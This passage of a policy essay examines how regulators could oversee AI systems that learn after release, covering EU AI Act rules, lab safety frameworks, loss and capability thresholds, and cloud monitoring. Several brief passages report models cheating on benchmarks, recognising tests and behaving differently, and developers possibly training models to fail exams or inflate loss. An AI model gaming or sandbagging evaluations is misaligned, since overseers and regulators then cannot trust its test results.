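Barez suggests keeping each system within a measured distance of the version that testers examined, and re-testing it automatically if it goes too far. He would also require logs of what the system learned, and separate the parts of a model that store safety behavior from the parts that learn. He also proposes monitoring the model's internal features. If researchers knew, say, 50 features that produce refusals, they could check them after every update and perhaps detect a change before it was visible in the model's behavior.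 He admits that researchers don't have mature tools for this.

### What the EU's code requires after release

Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, applies to providers of models with systemic risk. A provider that signs it must carry out a full risk assessment before release and send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. Several later events can require more testing.

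Throughout the model's life, the provider must run lighter tests at "trigger points" that it chooses and must justify. These can depend on time, training compute or the number of users, among other things. A provider whose model updates its weights could test it after every billion tokens of training, while monthly tests would make more sense for a system with a growing memory.

The provider must also do a new full assessment and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. One example in the code is a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities, which could come from further post-training, new tools or more inference compute. This list of causes doesn't include gradual learning, but these are only examples, and a large change caused by learning would seem to count.

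The deadline for the new assessment is less clear. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the assessment before it releases the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem. A nightly update could fall under either rule, because the provider deliberately built a system that learns but didn't choose what it learned that day. If every material update counted as deliberate, the provider would have to hold each one back for a full assessment, and a product that updates every two hours could hardly work that way. The second rule is more practical, but it gives providers a reason not to monitor their systems closely, since the time limit starts only when they become aware of a problem.

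Providers must also send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip the update if the model hasn't changed, but a system that has learned something significant wouldn't qualify for that exception. If the network assistant was among its provider's most capable models, the provider would have to assess it again by September, six months after its release in March. In July, the provider would have to do so only if it had noticed a material change.

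Providers can also skip the update if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one they have already assessed. The first exception could matter a good deal, because the old model may no longer be among the provider's most capable once the new one comes out. The six-month rule would then stop applying to the old model even if customers kept using it and it kept learning, though the other duties would continue.

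To help outsiders check on models after release, the code requires providers to give independent evaluators free access to the models' most capable versions. Providers may not train on the evaluators' test runs without permission. That rule would matter much more for a system that learned from every conversation.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single capability test result as a lower limit on what a model may do in real use. OpenAI monitors its models after release and records the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety might fail. Learning in use could be one of those conditions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a separate policy that commits the company to keep reassessing safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that new data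 can lead the company to revisit earlier safety assessments.

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the main reason to test a model again is a new version. When a post-training run ends, Google checks "various checkpoints" for significant new abilities. If it finds any that it thinks could undermine its case for the model's safety, it does a full assessment. It compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small improvements can't add up unnoticed. But a system that never stops learning has no obvious end to its training, and one that learns only by adding to its memory has no post-training run. Google does say that it manages risks before and after release, and that it may test more often if progress is faster than expected.

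Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on scheduled reports. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report covering all its publicly released models, so a model that had learned in use would be included without anyone having to decide whether it was new. The report must contain test results for each model, although the policy doesn't expressly require new tests each time. Anthropic also publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. It isn't clear whether this requirement would apply to a released model that slowly became more capable.

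Earlier versions of the policy set an interval for the tests themselves, at first three months. According to Anthropic (2026), the company extended it to six months in October 2024, after finishing one round three days late, to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. A system that learned every night would be updated about 180 times in six months.

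## Rules triggered by what a system can do

Retesting a system every few months does little good unless somebody has to act on the results. A capability-based trigger is a rule that applies because of what a system can do, however much compute its developer used to train it. Such a rule could close the scope gap, since it would apply to the start-up Larch as soon as its model could give dangerous answers about chemical weapons. It could also narrow the timing gap, because it would treat abilities gained in use the same as those present at release. However, somebody has to discover an ability before anyone can apply the rule to it.

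### Scores, judgements and comparisons

The simplest trigger is a test score. A law might cover every model that correctly answers at least 60% of the questions on a fixed chemistry exam. Anyone with access to the model can check this, but the score is only loosely related to how much the model would help a criminal.

A rule can instead depend on a judgement that the model has a specific dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a chemical weapon. Evaluators might combine exam results with chemists' opinions and trials in which novices attempt harmless versions of the work. Such a judgement is closer to the actual danger, but two competent teams can reach different conclusions. The companies that added safeguards against biological weapons in 2025 did so as a precaution, because they could not rule out that their models had the dangerous ability.

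Lawmakers can also compare a model with the most advanced ones, as EU law does, so they don't have to list the dangerous abilities in advance. But a model then drops out of scope when better ones overtake it, even though its abilities haven't changed.

### What EU law already allows

Under Article 51(1) of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators should establish with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities, but a model can fall into the category with less. If Larch trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that matched the best in the world, the model would belong to the category, and Larch would have the heavier duties from that moment.

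In practice this route is weak. The European Commission's guidelines leave the choice of tools to later delegated acts. Until the Commission adopts one, a provider has to notify it only once the provider knows that a model's training compute has crossed, or will cross, either the 10²⁵ threshold or the one for large modifications of a model already in the category. Larch could therefore owe the duties without realizing it, and without the Commission knowing that Larch exists.

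The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise its AI Office. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, taking account of the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data and compute, but also its benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, number of users, and how readily it learns new tasks. No single criterion is essential, so the Commission could designate a model trained with very little compute. The criterion about learning new tasks could also help the Commission cover systems that keep learning after release.

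A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new and objective reasons. If the request is refused, it can ask again six months later.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had designated any model on these grounds. Perhaps it hasn't needed to, because every model that matches the leaders may still take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ is consistent with this. It is also possible that some matching models took less than 10²⁵ and nobody has looked hard enough to find them.

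The Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures only since 2 August 2026, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*. Martino Lena worries that providers still partly define what "frontier" means. They also decide when to stop testing and which results to treat as conclusive, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. This matters a great deal for a trigger based on comparison, because two companies' test results may reflect differences in testing effort as much as differences between their models. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling providers how to make them.

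### The American interventions of June 2026

The US government has acted against particular models without relying on any published threshold. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a limited, less capable version of it, Fable 5. Anthropic tightly limited access to Mythos because of fears about cybersecurity, but made Fable widely available.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that this included people inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline. Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, discusses these "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

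The government did not publicly give capability as its reason for the order. Anthropic said the government had not specified its national security concerns, according to *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (AP, 2026). *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) linked the order to reports that officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. On 14 June a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities and said it had damaged the government's trust, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

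These are complaints about safeguards and a company's conduct. Capability surely mattered too, since nobody would care about bypassing the safeguards of a harmless model. But officials did not say what level of capability would lead to such an order, so other developers could not tell from the case whether their own models might prompt one. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

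The models returned on 1 July, according to the legal publication Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Outsiders can learn even less about the standard behind an informal request like this. Ten days before the action against Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up government vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but participation was voluntary.

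Poor safeguards seem to have prompted the American order, whereas a provider in the EU can't escape classification by pointing to good ones. The episode also shows that a government can act quickly when it is watching. But the US government was watching a famous company's flagship models, and it probably would not have noticed Larch.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that AI developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which falls between compute and capability as a measure of a model. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Pachocki considers better prediction the main source of the intelligence that other techniques then use.

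Evaluators calculate the loss on text that the model did not see in training:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ)

N is the number of tokens, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one half, the loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69. Perplexity is e^L, here 2, as if the model were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki uses "log-perplexity" for the loss itself.

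overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as in the formula above, these losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

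Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. He therefore proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. The proposal goes further than the triggers in the EU and California because developers would have to stop at a limit, not just file a report or run a test.

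Such a limit could take effect soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's figures in which the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. These rates are uncertain because OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of text from its own codebase. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

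Loss thresholds handle the scope gap better than compute thresholds do. A better training method lets a developer reach the same loss with fewer operations, so an efficient model could fall below a compute threshold and still trigger a loss threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who argues nearly the same thing, that loss is a better basis for limits than compute because much recent progress has come from compute efficiency.

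Developers can also forecast the loss of a large training run from smaller runs, which gives them some warning. Nobody has to guess in advance which dangerous abilities to look for.

### What the loss leaves out

Post-training comes after the point at which developers measure pretraining loss, so the measure can't include what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Kaplan raised this in his reply of 4 December. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. His best evidence came from OpenAI's own models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, which use Anthropic's internal version of a capability index:

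| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability "but not an upper bound".

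Epoch AI found that the best scores on its Capabilities Index, which puts many test results on one scale, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Yet Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A regulator who tracked only that loss would have seen very little progress.

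Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI were mostly based on the assumption that larger-scale pretraining was the path to more capable systems, just as companies were turning to other methods. Pretraining has since sped up again, which weakens the suggestion that it was stalling. But a limit on pretraining loss would still rely on the assumption he criticized. Kaplan adds that such a limit could push companies toward smaller pretrained models with heavier post-training, which may be less safe.

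Losses per token also can't be compared directly between companies whose models divide text differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment was not hard. The companies would also need to test on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a trusted third party could fairly easily put together a shared dataset.

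Developers might also cheat by making a model score worse, which is easier than making it score better. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

A subtler trick would be to mix a little noise into the predictions. If this cut the probability of every correct token by 5%, the loss would rise by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05. A model with a loss of 0.68 would then score 0.73 and appear not to have reached a limit of 0.70, although the word it ranks most likely would rarely change. Auditors could look for such tricks in the training code, or briefly retrain a copy of the model to bring out any hidden ability. Cheating is harder to define if a company has honest reasons to train for something other than predicting the next token.

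Larsen and colleagues still favor a loss limit, as a standard the industry could adopt now and improve later. They worry more about methods companies would discover during a pause but not use. If these leaked, other developers could catch up quickly. This could widen the scope gap in oversight, because some of those developers might be small and unknown.

According to Faisal, Kaplan supports sharing loss data but wants three other measures in place of a single limit. The first is a capability score that developers measure after post-training, such as Epoch AI's index. The second is a set of tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and the third is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures cover much more of what matters, but they lack the simplicity that made loss attractive, and they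 require companies large enough to have auditors on site.

### Who tests first

The case for a capability trigger rests on the fact that danger depends more on what a system can do than on what it cost. For the trigger to work as law, though, someone has to run the tests, the tests can't miss much, developers have to know whether the rule applies to them, and the results have to stay accurate for a while.

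The first obstacle is that somebody must test a system to learn whether the law requires anyone to test it. Larch has little reason to test voluntarily, because testing costs money and the only legal effect of a bad result is more duties. A rule that applied only to developers who *knew* of a dangerous ability would give them a reason not to test.

One reply is that the regulator can run the first test itself by buying access to any model on public sale. A thousand questions with answers of 5,000 tokens each come to 5 million tokens, which would cost $50 at $10 per million. Marking the answers and setting longer tasks would cost more, but a regulator could afford to screen every notable model on the market.

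Testing by a regulator after release does not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as those that hacked Hugging Face. It also comes too late for a dangerous model with public weights, because people may copy them before the regulator tests it. To cover these cases, the law would have to require every developer, however small, to run a short test before release. That would remove the circular problem of having to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it, but only by giving every developer a duty to test.

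### When tests come out too low

A model can fail a test for an ability it has. Testers may give it poor instructions or too few tools, and a more patient criminal may get better results. Testers may also stop too soon. If a model can carry out a cyberattack in 5% of attempts, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 100 attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to 0.6%.

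Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and Pachocki expects them to get better at recognizing tests. A developer who wants to avoid regulation could train a model to do badly on them.

Tests can also overestimate what a system can do. The US standards agency NIST describes agents that found benchmark answers online. When the testing company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. In another study, researchers gave models versions of benchmarks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

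Capability scores have a margin of error even when nobody manipulates the test. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its index, with an interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. If a legal threshold were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether the model was above it. Compute thresholds have this problem too, since the EU accepts estimates within 30%, but a developer can recalculate a compute total without running the model again.

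A regulator can allow for these errors by setting the trigger well below the level it fears. It could also require testers to fine-tune a copy of the model to bring out its abilities. The cautious standard that companies applied to biological weapons goes further by requiring safeguards unless testers can rule the ability out. All three approaches cause more false alarms, which are acceptable if the trigger leads only to a closer look, but much less so if it leads to a ban.

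### Certainty for small developers

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use but can't know what the finished model will be able to do. This is a serious problem for a small company. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, Larch's training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $2 million. If the model turned out to be dangerous and complying with the rules cost $10 million, Larch might have to abandon it. Investors would dislike even a small risk of that.

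The European Commission cited a similar concern when it chose compute to help define general-purpose models. It wanted conditions that many developers could check simply, and it said it would keep looking for other criteria that small companies could apply fairly easily. Forecasts from smaller training runs help somewhat, but they predict particular skills less reliably than overall performance, and the rule may depend on a particular skill.

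The EU's designation procedure offers a better approach. A designated provider's duties start when the Commission informs it, so it isn't in breach for the period before. A capability trigger could include a safe harbor based on the same principle. A developer that ran a published test in good faith, and whose model scored below the threshold, would have no further duties until the regulator notified it. That would give Larch some certainty, though only after it had paid for the training. The drawback is that a dangerous model would stay outside the rules until the regulator notified its developer.

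### Crossing the line between tests

Even an accurate test result becomes outdated if the system keeps learning. The network assistant described earlier succeeds in 4% of its break-in attempts in March, and that rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a night. If the law applies at 20%, the assistant reaches the threshold after 80 nights. If the next test is after six months, or about 180 nights, the assistant spends about 100 nights over the threshold before anyone knows.

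A regulator could link the interval to the last result. If s is the latest score, c the level at which the law applies and r the fastest plausible gain per night, the next test should come within

T = (c − s) / r

nights. With s at 4%, that is 80 nights. With s at 18%, it is ten. Testers would then work hardest on the systems closest to the line, and systems far below it would rarely need a test.

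The weak point is r, because learning doesn't always proceed smoothly. The customer service agent, for example, behaved well for 60 rounds and then suddenly began to behave badly. Repeatedly testing copies of a system as they learn could help to estimate r, but nobody has done this for long-running commercial systems. A cautious regulator would choose a high value for r and accept more tests.

### A cheap filter before the full test

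Most of these objections are weaker against a two-stage rule like the one Heim and Koessler propose, in which an easily applied filter decides which systems get a full test. They would use compute as the filter, but a rule can combine several. A model might need the full test if it exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP or did well on a short standard exam. The developer's size could be another filter.

The filters differ in what they catch:

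| Filter | Efficient small model | Gains from reinforcement learning | Learning through saved notes | Known before training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Missed | Included as compute, whatever the gain | Missed | Yes |
| Pretraining loss | Caught if the loss is low enough | Missed | Missed | Roughly |
| Short capability exam | Caught if it does well | Caught | Caught if repeated with the notes | No |

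Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year below the compute threshold, and ten are dangerous. A full test costs $500,000, so testing them all would cost $500 million. A short exam costs $1,000, flags nine of the ten dangerous models, and wrongly flags 5% of the others, or about 50. Running the exam on every model and the full test on the 59 it flags costs about $30 million. One dangerous model still gets through, but without the exam all ten would, unless the regulator found them some other way.

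The EU might be able to do part of this without new legislation. Article 51(3) lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators through a delegated act, and the guidelines imply that such an act could create new grounds for notification. The Commission could then require providers to report high benchmark scores as well as high training compute. One legal obstacle is that the Act compares models with the most advanced ones, so the Commission might have to keep raising the score that triggers notification.

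Under a two-stage rule, Larch's model would not trigger the compute filter, because its training used only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Larch would have to run the short exam before release, and a high score in chemistry would lead to a full test. If evaluators confirmed that the model could guide a novice through making a chemical weapon, Larch would have to add safeguards against that. It wouldn't need to prepare for every risk that concerns a frontier developer. Larch could try to train the model to fail the exam, so the regulator should keep some questions secret and repeat the exam on a sample of models.

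The network assistant's compute total triggered a full test in March, and the result was reassuring. For a system like this, the developer has to keep running the first stage. The developer could give the assistant a short set of break-in tasks after every nightly update and run a full test as soon as the success rate reached 10%. At 0.2 points a night, that would happen after 30 nights, leaving 50 more before the assistant crossed the 20% line. The developer could pause the updates in the meantime. With 200 attempts a night, chance alone would often move the score by two points, which would trigger some unnecessary full tests.

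Private copies make this harder. If 30 out of 1,000 customers' copies had become dangerous, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them 78% of the time (1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78). The developer would then know it had a problem, but not which other customers had dangerous copies. Testing security firms' copies first would probably find more of them.

Even frequent testing on a standard network can miss a danger that comes from local knowledge, such as the notes one copy of a system keeps on a customer's unpatched servers. To find it, evaluators would have to test that copy, with its notes, on a replica of the customer's network, which many customers would refuse to let them build.

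## Overseeing companies and computing in use

When each customer's copy of a model learns separately, it is hard to say which model a threshold or test applies to. A company-based trigger, which is a rule that applies because of a developer's size, spending or activity, avoids this problem by covering whatever the developer builds. Regulators can also monitor computing in use, either in the data centres that run AI systems or across a whole company.

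### The case for supervising companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares AI developers with banks. Once a drug has left the factory, its maker rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so financial regulators supervise the bank itself. An AI system that keeps learning is more like the bank's product than the drug.

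Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. By their count, five to ten American companies were building frontier systems in 2025. Legislators can follow a few companies' budgets more easily than the details of training, and the leading companies change more slowly than their models do.

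Supervising the company also covers dangers that don't come from any one model. For example, a developer might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also have hundreds of small models work together, each far below any compute threshold.

Overseeing companies also makes the timing gap easier to handle. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company could report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or deploying, and report major decisions in between. If testing showed that the network assistant had become good at breaking into networks by September, the developer would have to report it, and nobody would have to decide whether it was still the same model as in March.

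### Spending, revenue or total compute

The choice of measure decides which companies a rule covers. The table applies one compute threshold and three company-based measures to four invented developers.

| Developer | One training run above 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $1 billion a year on AI research | Over $500 million in revenue | Over 10²⁷ FLOP a year in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large AI company whose biggest run took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
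| Well-funded laboratory with no product yet, biggest run 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retailer with a mediocre model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Larch, biggest run 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | No | No | No | No |

Like the companies Anthropic's Kaplan described, the large company is at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. All three company-based measures cover it. Revenue is the least accurate measure overall, since it misses the laboratory and wrongly includes the retailer. Research spending is more accurate, but accountants would have to decide which salaries and servers count as general-purpose AI research. Total compute includes the experiments and failed runs that the EU leaves out of a model's count. It would also include the compute used to answer customers, so a company that only hosted other people's models might exceed the threshold.

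According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), California's $500 million revenue test applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it can't close the scope gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a rule that combines a model-based trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps some of the drawbacks of compute thresholds.

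California could go further if its Department of Technology recommended a test based on a company's total compute. The state's yearly review has to consider who counts as a "frontier developer", and the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets the aim of covering developers "who are themselves at the frontier". Developers can estimate their total compute in advance, which is one of the statute's criteria for a good definition.

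Federal policy has moved in the same direction. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would set requirements that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. According to Lawfare, the executive branch has also considered a self-regulatory body, like those in finance, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers.

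A company might try to escape a spending test by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already handle this in banking and labor law by looking at who controls the companies. An attempt would also be rather obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

### Small companies and users who teach

A company-based trigger is designed to leave out small companies. Larch's training run cost about $2 million, so Larch would have to spend 500 times as much to reach the $1 billion threshold. A threshold low enough to cover Larch would also cover a great many harmless companies.

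The scope gap would widen for some developers. A start-up that spent $14 million on a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed the EU's compute threshold but fall far below the spending test. Caputo points out that large-scale pretraining let regulators find the important companies by tracking the resources they used. A much more efficient method would remove that clue.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take this objection seriously. They expect that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, supervising the largest companies will still be necessary but will not be enough. A second set of rules might cover the smaller developers while there are few of them. For the rest of the risk, they say they "do not have any very good answer".

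Wilf-Townsend raises a different problem for company-based rules, whose supporters want to influence how developers behave while they build a model. Good conduct during development guarantees less if users' everyday work later changes the model in important ways. Wilf-Townsend sees this as a challenge to these rules, not a reason to give them up.

The challenge is more serious when models learn on users' computers than when they learn on the developer's servers. If all the private copies run on its servers, the developer can test them, limit what they learn and report on them, so regular reports on everything a company deploys would still work fairly well. If users download the model and it learns on their own computers, the developer may have nothing to report. Company-based rules could then affect only the decision to release such a model.

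Goemans and colleagues add that company rules work poorly for open-weight models and for development spread across many organisations. Licensing could also protect established companies from competition, and compliance could turn into a formality. They see company rules as a foundation for more specific oversight.

### How inference can replace training

A developer or user can often get more from a model by spending more computation on each answer. The simplest method is to let the model try many times and keep an attempt that works. Suppose Larch's model, with 50 billion parameters, finds a working way into a computer system in 1% of attempts. The chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is:

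1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If each attempt takes 5,000 tokens, all 300 attempts take 2 × 50 billion × 5,000 × 300, or 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is one twenty-millionth of the compute used to train the model. A single A100 chip running at half its top speed could do this in about 15 minutes.

Making many attempts works well for hacking because the attacker can easily tell which one succeeded. It works less well when checking an answer is slow or dangerous, as with a recipe for a chemical weapon, and it doesn't help if the model lacks an essential fact. The attempts also have to be fairly independent, because 300 attempts are no better than one if the model makes the same mistake every time.

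More elaborate methods combine many attempts. Goemans and colleagues cite an experiment in which a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. It used recursive self-aggregation, repeatedly merging its own draft solutions into better ones. Pre-training this model took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold, if its developer used 36 trillion tokens, as it did for the smallest model in the same family. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

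*Beyond Training* suggests that an ability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute at inference. These figures are illustrative and don't come from an experiment. Suppose the smaller model needs an extra 10¹⁸ FLOP for each task, or about 70 cents of chip time at the prices Heim and Koessler assumed. The larger model then becomes cheaper overall only after about 100 million tasks. A company with a popular chatbot would therefore train the larger model, while a criminal who needs ten good answers would use the smaller one and pay about $7 for the extra chip time.

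### Gains that don't come from the model

Goemans and colleagues describe three kinds of "non-model gains", which are improvements in what a system can do without any advance in the underlying model. One is *inference gain*, which comes from extra inference.

*Systems gain* comes from what developers build around the model, such as tools, instructions, teams of agents or fine-tuning for a narrow job. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complicated system around Anthropic's Claude Code for cyber-espionage. Systems like these can be cheap to build, and once someone publishes the design, anyone can copy it.

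*Asset gain* comes from giving the model something its developer and testers never had, such as secret data about viruses or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Asset gain is hard to test for because people who hold such assets rarely share them.

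Their paper lists continual learning as a possible fourth source of gains. In practice it overlaps with the others, because an agent that saves better methods for its work is producing a systems gain itself. They recommend that testers estimate what a person could get from a model with a given amount of resources and time, rather than look for the model's absolute limit. In the break-in example, a tester might give each model $1,000 of inference and a week. The result would still become outdated as inference got cheaper.

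### Controls on running systems

Commercial providers already have many of the technical tools for overseeing inference. *Beyond Training* rates 20 measures and finds that 15 rest on technology that at least one major provider uses in its products. Providers count the tokens in each request, identify account holders, limit how fast a customer can use a model, filter answers, restrict what agents may do, and suspend accounts. Two measures need a few more years of work, and two others, including mathematical proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer, need more basic research. Tracking each request's energy use as a form of oversight is still speculative.

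Having the technology does not guarantee reliable oversight. *Beyond Training* rates 13 of the 20 measures adequate against a user with few resources, six against a user with moderate resources and three against a state. It rates none adequate against a state that runs the system itself, because that state can turn the controls off. These ratings are one researcher's judgements.

These controls mostly address how people use a system, not what it has learned. A token count can stay the same while an agent becomes more dangerous. Attestation, in which secure hardware certifies which code and model are running, could help more because it could reveal that the network assistant's weights had changed since March. But a system that updates its weights every night would need a new certificate each day, and somebody would still have to test whether the changes were dangerous, since the certificate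 wouldn't show that.

### Watching customers in the cloud

Cloud companies rent chips to people who run their own models, so they could see some of the use that AI developers can't. Goemans and colleagues discuss three kinds of cloud oversight. A cloud company could verify its customers' identities, as banks do. It could search their prompts and answers for signs of misuse. It could also look for unusual patterns in how much computation they use, since a search for software vulnerabilities may need a great deal of inference.

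Each signal is weak alone. Suppose a cloud company has a million customers, 100 of whom are planning serious harm. A content check that catches 90% of the dangerous customers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 90 dangerous customers and about 10,000 innocent ones, more than staff could realistically examine. If the company considered only customers whom an equally accurate, independent check on computing patterns also flagged, it would be left with 81 dangerous customers and about 100 innocent ones, which staff could examine.

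Real signals would rarely be so independent. A security company that looks for vulnerabilities all day would set off both checks, so its verified identity would matter. Dangerous uses also may not stand out. *Beyond Training* warns that such uses will need less computation as methods improve, so an alarm calibrated in 2026 could soon miss them.

Some monitoring already exists. According to *Beyond Training*, in May 2026 OpenAI kept logs for detecting abuse for 30 days by default, though some customers could arrange for it to keep none. Google's cloud service kept prompts and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos and Fable, regardless of the developer's own practice.

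Extending this to every customer would raise serious privacy problems. Checking individual prompts is legally closer to reading people's messages than to collecting company accounts, and it isn't settled whether European data protection law would allow it on the necessary scale. Critics have also argued that identity checks for cloud customers conflict with privacy rules. Stored prompts can also leak. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos put fake secrets into about two million prompts to popular AI services, and outsiders later used some of those secrets, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

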